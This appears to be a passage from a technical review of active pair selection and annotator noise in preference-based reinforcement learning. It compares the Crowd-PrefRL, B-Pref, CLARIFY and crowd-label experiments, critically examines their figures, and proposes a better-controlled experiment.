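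Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, weight the annotators with a method called the Spectral Meta-Learner, which needs no correct answers to compare against. It codes each answer as +1 or −1 and measures how each pair of annotators' answers vary together. If the errors are independent and each answer is correct equally often, the covariance between annotators $i$ and $j$ is

$$
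(1-2e_i)(1-2e_j) .
$$

In the example, the best annotator has a covariance of 0.16 with each of the others, while the two weaker ones have a covariance of only 0.04 with each other. These values match reliabilities $1-2e$ of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. With those reliabilities as weights, the best annotator would outvote the other two, and the error rate would return to 10%. The Spectral Meta-Learner takes its weights from the main direction of variation in the whole table (its leading eigenvector), including the variance of each annotator's own answers. With only three annotators, these variances even out the weights to about 0.68, 0.52 and 0.52, so the two weaker annotators still win whenever they agree. In larger crowds, the covariances between annotators have more influence, and the weights become more nearly proportional to the reliabilities. Someone who answers at random gets a weight near zero,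 and someone who has mixed up the buttons gets a negative one.

Chhan and colleagues tested the method with simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, most of whom had error rates between 15 and 40%. They drew 100 random crowds of each size for a walking task. The weighted labels had fewer errors than the majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by less than 4 percentage points. They also had fewer errors than the best individual in nearly every crowd. The advantage was greatest when the annotators differed most in reliability, as the theory predicts.

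They then trained policies with labels from two crowds of 15 people. In one crowd, chosen because weighting worked well there, the weighted labels were about 4 points more accurate. The policies trained on those labels earned higher returns on all three tasks. On two of the tasks, the returns were close to those from error-free labels. In the other crowd, weighting made little difference to the labels and usually less to the returns. The averages leave out the best two and worst two of ten runs.

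The weights can also show that people want different things. In one test, 11 simulated annotators preferred a robot that moved forward and 4 preferred one that jumped high. Early in training, the two groups had clearly different weights. Later the robot did both well, so the groups' answers agreed and their weights no longer distinguished them. With a fixed dataset, training would not remove such a disagreement, because the recordings don't change. A project would have to either choose whose preferences to follow or learn a separate reward function for each group.

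In these experiments, every annotator labelled every pair, so they don't test whether it is better to collect several labels per pair or to label more pairs. With 15 people who each make errors 30% of the time, the majority answer is wrong 5% of the time and provides 0.71 bits on an evenly split pair. One answer on each of 15 such pairs would provide 1.78 bits in total. The policies also kept acting in the environment, so the setting wasn't offline. Chhan and colleagues always selected pairs by disagreement, so the experiments don't compare active and random selection either.

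Active selection can also distort estimates of annotators' reliability. In the earlier example, the same person would mislabel 9% of random pairs and 16% of pairs with an expected difference of zero. An annotator who joins late and sees mostly hard pairs could therefore look careless. Having every annotator label the same few random pairs would give a fairer comparison.

### Scripted annotators with human-like faults

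Experiments can simulate such faults without recruiting people. The best-known set of scripted annotators comes from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for the older online setting. The program scores each segment and prefers $A$ with probability

$$
P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\,(r_t^A - r_t^B)\right)},
$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$, $\beta$ sets how consistently the annotator picks the higher score, and $\gamma$ sets how much earlier steps count. Changing one setting at a time gives six annotators:

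| Annotator | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Error-free | Always prefers the segment with the higher return |
| Noisy | Follows the formula with $\beta = 1$, so most errors fall on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers, whatever the pair |
| Short-sighted | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so later steps count more |
| Skipping | Declines when both segments are poor |
| Undecided | Answers "equal" when the returns are close |

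For the short-sighted annotator, the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight and the first 25 steps only 7%. It will prefer a robot that stumbles at first and then walks well to one that walks well and stumbles at the end. These errors are systematic, so repeating the question would not correct them. The thresholds for skipping and ties rise with the current policy's average return, so both annotators become more demanding as the policy improves. *RIME* (2024) uses similar scripted annotators.

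Lee and colleagues used these annotators to test two algorithms that select pairs by disagreement. The policies generally did well when the labels were correct, including with the skipping and undecided annotators, but often did poorly with the mistaken and noisy ones. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, the skipping and undecided annotators led to better policies than the error-free one. This fits the calculation above, in which admitting uncertainty does much less harm than guessing.

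Lee and colleagues compared selection rules on the same four-legged robot, with ten runs for each. Disagreement and the entropy score led to better policies than random selection. A coverage rule based on distances between states did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. Uncertainty scores also drew more "equal" answers from the undecided annotator, and so fewer clear preferences, yet produced higher returns. Lee and colleagues give this as a general ranking for the task and don't discuss whether it changed when the annotator was mistaken or short-sighted. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that active selection tolerates wrong labels, particularly on a fixed dataset.

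Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) later used all six annotators in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, but they selected pairs by disagreement throughout because they were comparing reward models.

An alternative to changing the selection rule is to change the loss. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, which replaces targets of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, on labels from the mistaken annotator, but it barely helped. One possible reason is that the penalty for contradicting a label can still grow without limit. If the reward model gives the recorded answer a probability of 0.001, the smoothed loss is about 6.6. A loss that allows for 10% random reversals raises that probability to about 0.1, so the penalty is 2.3 and can't go much higher. This limits the damage from a wrong label, but it also slows learning from a correct one that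 contradicts the model.

Removing suspicious labels has the same drawback. According to Mu and colleagues, *RIME* identifies wrong labels by their unusually high loss. But active selection looks for pairs on which the reward models may be wrong. A label that contradicts the models could be a mistake or a correction to their error, and the loss alone can't distinguish the two.

### Choosing questions that people can answer

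*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem at the selection step. In its example, a household robot needs to learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. The question that divides this range in half compares 4.9 with 5.1, which nobody can tell apart.

Volume removal chooses the pair whose answer is expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. With two options, its score is $2\bar P(1-\bar P)$, where $\bar P$ is the average prediction. The score rises as $\bar P$ approaches 50% and is highest there, so it ranks pairs exactly as the entropy score does. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice achieves the maximum score, even though such a pair is useless. They suggest that the rule had worked in practice only because the search usually failed to find these pairs.

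They replaced volume removal with information gain, which gives identical trajectories the lowest possible score. In four simulated environments, with 100 random reward functions each, information gain learned faster than volume removal. The simulated annotators also made fewer mistakes than with volume removal, especially in the early questions, and slightly fewer than on random pairs. So active selection doesn't always increase the error rate, at least when the annotators follow the model used to compute the score. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same early reduction in wrong answers compared with volume removal.

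Most of this should carry over to a fixed dataset, because Bıyık and colleagues searched a fixed set of 500,000 randomly generated pairs in their simulations. But their rewards were weighted sums of known features, and a neural network trained on few labels is much more likely to misjudge which questions people will find easy.

Adding an "about equal" option reduced mistakes further. In their model of how people use it, when the rewards differ by 1, labellers choose wrongly 12% of the time and answer "about equal" 38% of the time. Without the option, they choose wrongly 27% of the time. An "about equal" answer also suggests that the true difference is small.

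In user studies, 15 people answered questions about two simulations, and 12 people answered questions about a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen them. They found the information gain questions significantly easier in every environment. In both simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from their answers to those questions. The studies didn't include random pairs, so they show that information gain is better than volume removal but not that it is better than random selection.

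Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty, such as one for the time a question takes to answer, from each question's information gain. They prove that it is best to stop when no remaining question's information gain exceeds its penalty. Labelling errors make this happen sooner. At a 30% error rate, a question with a penalty above 0.12 bits isn't worth asking, even if half the models predict one answer with certainty and half predict the other.

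### Steering an offline search away from ambiguity

CLARIFY, a method by Mu and colleagues, learns from the questions that annotators decline to answer. It trains a separate network to turn each segment into a point, called an embedding, and uses the distance between two points to predict whether people will see a clear difference between the two segments.

The training combines two rules. The first moves the segments of a clearly judged pair apart and those of an ambiguous pair together. On its own, this rule can overfit a small set of labels or place ambiguous segments at the same point. The second takes two clearly judged pairs and moves the two winners towards each other, the two losers towards each other, and each winner away from the other pair's loser. Any two clearly judged pairs can be combined this way, so 100 of them provide 4,950 combinations.

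CLARIFY then groups candidate pairs by distance and checks how often the labelled pairs at each distance were clear. It draws pairs at random, giving more weight to distances where clear pairs are common, and uses ensemble disagreement to choose among the pairs drawn. If 80% of the labelled pairs at one distance were clear and 60% at another, the ratio of clear to ambiguous pairs is 4 at the first and 1.5 at the second. The rule averages a weight based on this ratio with one based on the difference between the clear and ambiguous shares, so pairs at the second distance are drawn less often but not excluded.

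Keeping some less clear pairs seems to help. Mu and colleagues also tried choosing the pairs most likely to be clear, and success fell from 78% to 61% on a dial-turning task and from 68% to 49% on a sweeping task. They suggest that the chosen pairs were too similar. Another likely reason is that the reward model could already predict many of the answers.

For the main tests, Mu and colleagues used the robot-arm datasets of Choi and colleagues, with better recordings for three tasks so that the methods wouldn't all fail. Each method had 1,000 questions per task. The scripted annotator skipped a question if the difference in return was less than a set fraction of an average segment's return. These are the average success rates over seven tasks:

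| Method | Skips below 50% of average return | Skips below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| CLARIFY | 58% | 55% |
| OPRL (disagreement) | 46% | 40% |
| LiRE (ranked lists) | 37% | 33% |
| Plain reward model | 25% | 23% |

The comparison between CLARIFY and OPRL is the most useful, because both train the same kind of reward model and differ mainly in how they choose pairs. The annotator answered 47 to 76% of CLARIFY's questions on the four tasks where Mu and colleagues measured this, compared with 13 to 32% of OPRL's. LiRE was at a disadvantage because it normally learns from ties, which were discarded here.

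OPRL also did much better than the plain model despite receiving fewer answers, which matches the *B-Pref* result. But the figures for the plain model are inconsistent. Its success rate on the dial-turning task is 14% in the main comparison and 57% in a test of different label budgets, although both used 1,000 questions. On both this task and the sweeping task, the plain model's figure in the budget test is identical to OPRL's in the main comparison, so one of the tables probably has a wrong label. CLARIFY without its two training rules also scored 40% on the sweeping task, although Mu and colleagues describe this version as similar to OPRL, which scored 61%. A ten-point difference between methods on a single task may therefore mean little.

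The scripted annotator in these tests never gave a wrong answer. It skipped ambiguous pairs, whereas a person might guess. Mu and colleagues did collect some human labels, but they gave these labels themselves and their instructions listed the same components as the simulator's reward. They labelled 100 pairs per run for a walking robot, with three runs per method:

| Measure | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
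| Questions answered | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Policy return | 421 | 266 |

The script answered only 16% of OPRL's questions on this task. The researchers answered 53%, but a third of their answers were wrong. People may therefore answer many questions that a script would skip, and so introduce errors where a skip would have been harmless.

If every pair split the reward models evenly, the combined effect of answer rate and accuracy would make a question chosen by CLARIFY worth about 0.28 bits and one chosen by OPRL about 0.04. Three runs on one task are too few to establish how large the advantage usually is, and neither method was compared with random pairs. The labels also came from people who knew the task and the reward, so paid annotators without that knowledge could find the same clips harder to judge.

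## Experiments with crowd workers' labels

Two experiments compared active and random selection using labels from paid crowd workers, and their results conflict. Yuan and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of three selection rules, and selecting pairs by disagreement produced better policies than random selection on both tasks. Zhou and Biyik reused labels from the same project and found that active selection helped none of their five methods. Both results could be right, because the experiments used different tasks, chose from different pools and measured success differently.

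### How the workers produced the labels

Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 people aged 18 to 45 from many professions, none of whom had worked on reinforcement learning or robotics. They wanted the kind of cheap, non-expert labels that a real project would buy. Their published collection lists 29 tasks with 2,000 comparisons each, or about 580 per worker if split equally.

Each worker received a description of the task, rules for judging the clips, and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. When comparing clips of a simulated car turning left at a junction, workers had to prefer a car that reached the finish, then one that didn't crash or leave the road, then the faster one, in that order of priority. They could answer "equal" only if the average speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. For video games, workers also had to play the game for at least ten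 minutes before labelling.

To catch careless work, the researchers included a few pairs that experts had already labelled, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They also checked answers during labelling and improved the task descriptions when they saw common problems.

They tested these measures on the left-turn task. Experts labelled a sample of segments, and five crowd workers each labelled 100 under three conditions: with the task description alone, with the examples added, and with the examples and the filter. Agreement with the experts rose with each addition and reached 98%.

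That figure covers only the labels that passed the filter, and Yuan and colleagues don't report how many failed. If the filter removed a fifth of the answers, 100 usable labels would require 125 answers. The left-turn rules also require little judgement. For a hopping robot, workers had to decide whether it had an "unstable center of gravity", and careful people can disagree about when leaning becomes unstable. They also had to consider how much energy the robot used, which a clip doesn't show directly. Agreement on such tasks may be well below 98%.

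The filter may also miss the errors that matter most for active selection. If the expert-labelled pairs are typical of the dataset, many of them are easy. A worker could label 95% of them correctly and pass, but still choose the worse segment in 30% of near-ties. A selection rule that favours uncertain pairs would give that worker more near-ties, which the filter hardly tested.

### Crowd labels compared with scripted ones

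Policies trained with rewards learned from crowd labels performed about as well as those trained with rewards learned from scripted labels. On the 21 D4RL tasks for which the collection lists crowd comparisons, policies trained with implicit Q-learning averaged 59 with the true reward, 54 with rewards learned from scripted labels and 53 with rewards learned from crowd labels, where 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is an expert's. These averages use the simpler of the two reward networks tested. The small gap between crowd and scripted labels is weaker evidence than it looks, because a policy can do well on some of these tasks just by copying the recordings.

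Crowd labels sometimes gave better results than scripted ones. On the left-turn task, policies succeeded 70% of the time with crowd labels, 52% with scripted labels and 53% with a hand-written reward. The hand-written reward combined eight components, and Yuan and colleagues had revised it several times. They show one case in which the policy trained on it drove into the car ahead, while the policy trained on crowd labels stopped and waited. In the video game Breakout, the average score was 34 with crowd labels, 3 with scripted labels and 80 with the true reward.

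A label that contradicts the formula may therefore be due to a flaw in the formula rather than a mistake by the worker. This makes it hard to say how noisy crowd labels are, because counting every disagreement as an error will include sensible judgements that the formula doesn't capture.

### A hundred new labels for each rule

Yuan and colleagues compared selection rules on two tasks. In one, a four-legged robot walks through a medium-sized maze to a goal. In the other, a one-legged robot hops forward, and the recordings range from poor to fairly good. For random selection, workers labelled 100 pairs drawn from the dataset. For each active rule, workers first labelled 20 random pairs, and the researchers trained three reward models on the answers. Workers then labelled the 40 pairs that the rule scored highest. The researchers retrained the models and used the rule to choose another 40.

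One active rule used disagreement, meaning the variance of the three models' predicted probabilities, and the other used the entropy score. The variance of the models' votes would be the same for every split pair, because three models can only split two to one.

The table adds the results that the same type of reward network and the same offline algorithm achieved with the full set of 2,000 crowd labels. The figures after ± show the spread over three runs:

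| Task | Random, 100 labels | Disagreement, 100 labels | Entropy score, 100 labels | Full set, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 46.95 ± 11.91 | 64.43 ± 6.57 | 62.69 ± 7.51 | 62.69 ± 7.51 |
| Hopping robot | 42.75 ± 5.27 | 63.28 ± 8.58 | 44.53 ± 6.83 | 87.1 ± 6.1 |

On the hopping task, choosing pairs by disagreement scored about 20 points higher than choosing them at random. That is nearly half the gain from labeling 2,000 random pairs instead of 100. Choosing by entropy gained less than 2 points, perhaps because the entropy score ranks ties highest.

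In the maze, both active rules scored much higher than random selection, and the disagreement rule with 100 labels did about as well as the full set. However, two of the maze scores match other results in the preprint, including their spreads. The entropy rule's score is the same as the score for the full set of crowd labels, and random selection's is the same as the score for CQL, a different offline algorithm, with 2,000 crowd labels. The preprint contains no explanation of these matches, which alone don't show that any figure is wrong. Until someone explains them, the hopping task provides safer evidence.

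#### How much the result can support

If the spreads are standard deviations, disagreement's lead is about 3.5 times its standard error on the hopping task and about 2.2 times in the maze. Three runs are few, but training randomness alone would rarely produce a lead as large as the one on the hopping task.

The choice of pairs also introduces luck, in addition to training. Yuan and colleagues describe collecting 100 labels for each rule, apparently once, and then repeating the training three times. If so, a lucky or unlucky set of pairs would affect all three runs in the same way, and the reported spread would not include that effect. Suppose 2% of the pairs in the dataset show a kind of fall that the reward model needs in its training data. A random draw of 100 pairs would contain none of them 13% of the time, and retraining on the same labels would not fix that. The disagreement rule also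 depends on luck, because its first 20 pairs are random.

The researchers don't report how many workers answered "equal" under each rule, or how often the answers matched expert labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing pairs by disagreement led workers to make more mistakes. It does show the net effect, because the better policies were trained on labels that included any extra mistakes. This makes it a more realistic test than one that applies the same error rate to every pair.

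The choice of pairs also mattered less than the choice of reward network and policy-training algorithm. With the full set of crowd labels for the hopping robot, replacing the simple reward network with a transformer lowered the score from 87 to 23. Keeping the simple network but training the policy with CQL lowered it to 2. Someone with limited time should probably get these two choices right before working on the selection rule. The large differences also show that policies on this task depend heavily on the learned reward, which makes the task suitable for comparing selection rules.

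The active rules were also practical for workers, since they required only two pauses for retraining, whereas a rule that updates after every answer would have needed close to a hundred. Yuan and colleagues describe the added overhead as small. They don't mention removing near-duplicates, so each batch of 40 pairs may contain some, but selecting pairs by disagreement still beat random selection.

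### Five methods on the recorded labels

Zhou and Biyik used the published crowd labels to test the same five ways of representing uncertainty that they had tested with scripted labels. They averaged the results over 12 tasks, with five runs per task. None predicted the held-out labels well, and none did better with active selection than with random selection, although the ensemble had clearly gained from active selection with scripted labels.

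A major advantage of recorded labels is that researchers can reuse them. Once workers have labelled 2,000 pairs, researchers can hide the labels and reveal only those for the pairs that a rule selects. They can then repeat the experiment with many different starting pairs without paying for more labels, so the results would depend less on one random draw. They can also compare several rules using the same set of labels.

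Zhou and Biyik present the crowd-label results only as curves averaged over all the tasks, without the significance tests or separate results for each task that they provide for scripted labels. The averages may hide gains on some tasks and losses on others.

#### Did the workers want different things?

Zhou and Biyik think disagreement among the workers is the likely cause. Their method assumes one annotator with one set of preferences, and its probability distribution over reward functions has a single peak. If some workers prefer speed and others prefer stability, no single reward function can match all their answers. Zhou and Biyik suggest that methods that can represent several peaks, such as particle filters, might do better but would probably be slower.

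The workers' instructions allow for some differences in preference. For the running and hopping robots, the rules combine distance, energy and stability, and each worker has to decide when instability outweighs distance. But everyone received the same rules and examples, and the filter removed labels that differed too much from the experts' judgement. These steps were meant to make workers apply one standard. If they worked as well on the other tasks as on the left turn, large differences in preference are unlikely.

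The explanation also doesn't fit all five methods equally well. The Kalman filter and the Laplace approximation are limited to single-peaked beliefs, but an ensemble can contain very different reward functions and last-layer sampling can represent a distribution with several peaks, and active selection didn't help those two methods either. Adding peaks wouldn't fully solve the problem, because there is no way to determine which preferences to apply to a pair if the model's input doesn't include who answered.

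Mixed preferences also have to be common to lower log-likelihood much. Suppose two equally large groups of workers agree on 80% of pairs, have opposite preferences on the other 20%, and never make mistakes. The best possible average log-likelihood is then -0.14, compared with 0 for perfect prediction and -0.69 for a coin toss, so a model could still fit these labels well. If the groups disagreed on 60% of pairs, the best possible average would be -0.42, but such a large conflict should be easy to detect.

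Yuan and colleagues report that reward models trained on crowd labels reached high and stable accuracy on four walking and running tasks, and that the learned rewards correlated strongly with the hand-written ones. They don't make clear whether they measured accuracy on held-out labels, so overfitting could explain some of the accuracy. The correlation is harder to explain by overfitting, and it suggests that most workers followed roughly the same standard on these tasks.

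A direct check would have several workers label the same pairs more than once. Workers who answer consistently but disagree with each other probably have different preferences. If a worker changes an answer when a pair is repeated, the cause is more likely to be inattention or a difficult pair. Zhou and Biyik don't report such a check, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

#### Other possible causes

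The smaller pool may have reduced the benefit of choosing which pairs to label. In their main experiments, Zhou and Biyik searched 150,000 pairs per task. The crowd collection has at most 2,000, and some of these are needed for testing. If the usefulness of pairs follows a bell curve, the best 60 pairs average 3.6 standard deviations above the mean in a pool of 150,000 and 2.3 in a pool of 2,000. This would reduce the advantage over random selection by more than a third but not remove it, so the small pool is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

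It is also unclear how the labels correspond to the tasks. Zhou and Biyik describe the crowd results as averages over all 12 tasks in the main experiments, which include mazes with a rolling ball and expert recordings of a hand twirling a pen. The crowd collection lists no comparisons for the ball mazes or for these pen recordings. For the ball mazes, workers marked key moments in a single clip instead of comparing two. If some tasks used unsuitable labels, all five methods would do badly on them, whichever pairs they chose.

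Zhou and Biyik use 50-step segments by default, but the workers compared 200-step segments of the walking, running and hopping robots. A label on a long segment doesn't necessarily apply to part of it, because a robot preferred over 200 steps for staying upright may have been slower during the first 50. Cutting the segments would therefore create wrong labels, while keeping them whole would make it harder to tell which steps determined the label.

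Zhou and Biyik also don't explain how they handled ties. Workers could answer "equal", but the paper defines a label as a preference for one of the two segments. Leaving ties out would shrink the pool further, and counting each one as a win for one side would add labels that nobody gave. If a quarter of the answers were ties and the winner of each was picked at random, even a model that predicted every other answer perfectly could reach only -0.17.

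The Kalman filter's settings may not have suited human labels either. Zhou and Biyik chose its allowance for label noise for error rates of about 5 to 10% and found the filter sensitive to this setting. If crowd workers gave unexpected answers more often than that, the filter would have changed its estimate too much after each one. This can't explain why the ensemble failed to gain, since the ensemble doesn't use this setting.

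These problems could all be present at once, and without separate results for each task, nobody can tell how much each problem contributed. The benefit found with scripted labels didn't carry over to this set of crowd labels, but the cause could be the workers, the pool or the way the experiment used the labels.

### Why the two tests can disagree

The main differences are easiest to see side by side:

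| | Test with new labels | Test with recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2 | 12 |
| Available pairs | Any pair from the offline dataset | At most 2,000 labelled pairs per task |
| Labels per run | 100 | 68 by default |
| Active score | Disagreement or entropy | Information gain by default |
| Runs per task | 3 | 5 |
| Measure of success | Policy return | Log-likelihood of held-out labels |
| Result | Disagreement beat random selection on both tasks | No active version beat random selection |

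The most important difference may be the measure of success. Log-likelihood depends on the exact probabilities the reward model predicts, but a policy can benefit if the model only ranks good behaviour above bad more reliably. When test labels contain mistakes, improving log-likelihood can conflict with improving the ranking.

Suppose a reward model gives the better segment of a pair a 70% chance of being preferred, and more informative labels raise this to 80%. If all the test labels are correct, the average log-likelihood rises by 0.13. If 20% of them are wrong, it rises by only 0.03. If 30% are wrong, it falls by 0.03, because the workers chose the better segment only 70% of the time and an 80% prediction is overconfident.

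Errors in the test labels also make a model's improvement at predicting winners look smaller than it is. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a 10-point improvement in accuracy shows up as only 6 points. If 30% are wrong, it shows up as 4. Zhou and Biyik averaged over many runs, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct this shrinkage.

The measures can also diverge in the other direction, because the pairs that matter most to the policy may be rare among the held-out pairs. Yuan and colleagues didn't report prediction quality for the three rules, and Zhou and Biyik didn't report policies trained on the crowd labels, so the two experiments have no measure in common.

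Differences between tasks are another possible explanation. Even with scripted labels, active selection can help greatly on one task and do harm on another, so two successes are compatible with an average gain of zero over 12 tasks. The two experiments have at most one task in common, because the maze with the four-legged robot is not among the kinds of task that Zhou and Biyik describe.

The test with new labels is closer to the situation of someone about to pay for labels, because the rule could search the whole dataset, workers answered the questions it chose, and the result was a policy. However, that test is too small to show how often active selection helps. The test with recorded labels covers more tasks, but too much about its labels is unclear for it to show that active selection fails with crowd workers in general.

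### Human labels on language-model answers

Language-model research is a useful comparison because it has much larger collections of recorded human preferences. One selection rule favours pairs about which the reward model is uncertain, but also spreads the labels over different prompts. On two popular datasets, one of which contains human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, this rule needed 33 to 68% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same log-likelihood. Choosing by uncertainty alone tended to select redundant pairs.

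Many people had given these preferences before the experiment began. Active selection can therefore help even with recorded labels from a mix of annotators. This makes it less likely that crowd labels as such caused the failure on the robot tasks, although the people who judged the summaries may have agreed with each other more than those who labeled the robot tasks did.

The saving doesn't transfer directly to robots. The Reddit experiment continued to about 24,000 labels, roughly 350 times the 68 in a typical run on the robot tasks. It also measured variety using features from a pretrained language model, and robot projects usually lack such features. Results for language models are mixed too, given the doubts raised in *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

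### A test that could settle the matter

A more informative experiment on robot tasks could have workers label 100 pairs chosen at random and 100 chosen by disagreement for each of ten tasks, and repeat this five times with new pairs. This would take 10,000 labels, about a sixth of the 58,000 comparisons in Yuan and colleagues' crowd collection. With five sets of labels per rule, researchers could measure how much the results depend on which pairs happen to be chosen, which they can't do by retraining on a single set.

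The same workers should label pairs from both rules without knowing which rule chose each pair. Otherwise, a difference between groups of workers could look like a difference between rules. Some pairs should appear twice so researchers can compare how often workers make mistakes or answer "equal" under each rule.

A shared test set would make the two measures comparable. Having five workers each label the same 200 random pairs for every task would require another 10,000 labels. Their combined answers would contain fewer random mistakes than single labels, and the splits between them would show where people really disagree. The researchers could then report log-likelihood and policy return for the same reward models and check whether active selection improves one without the other.
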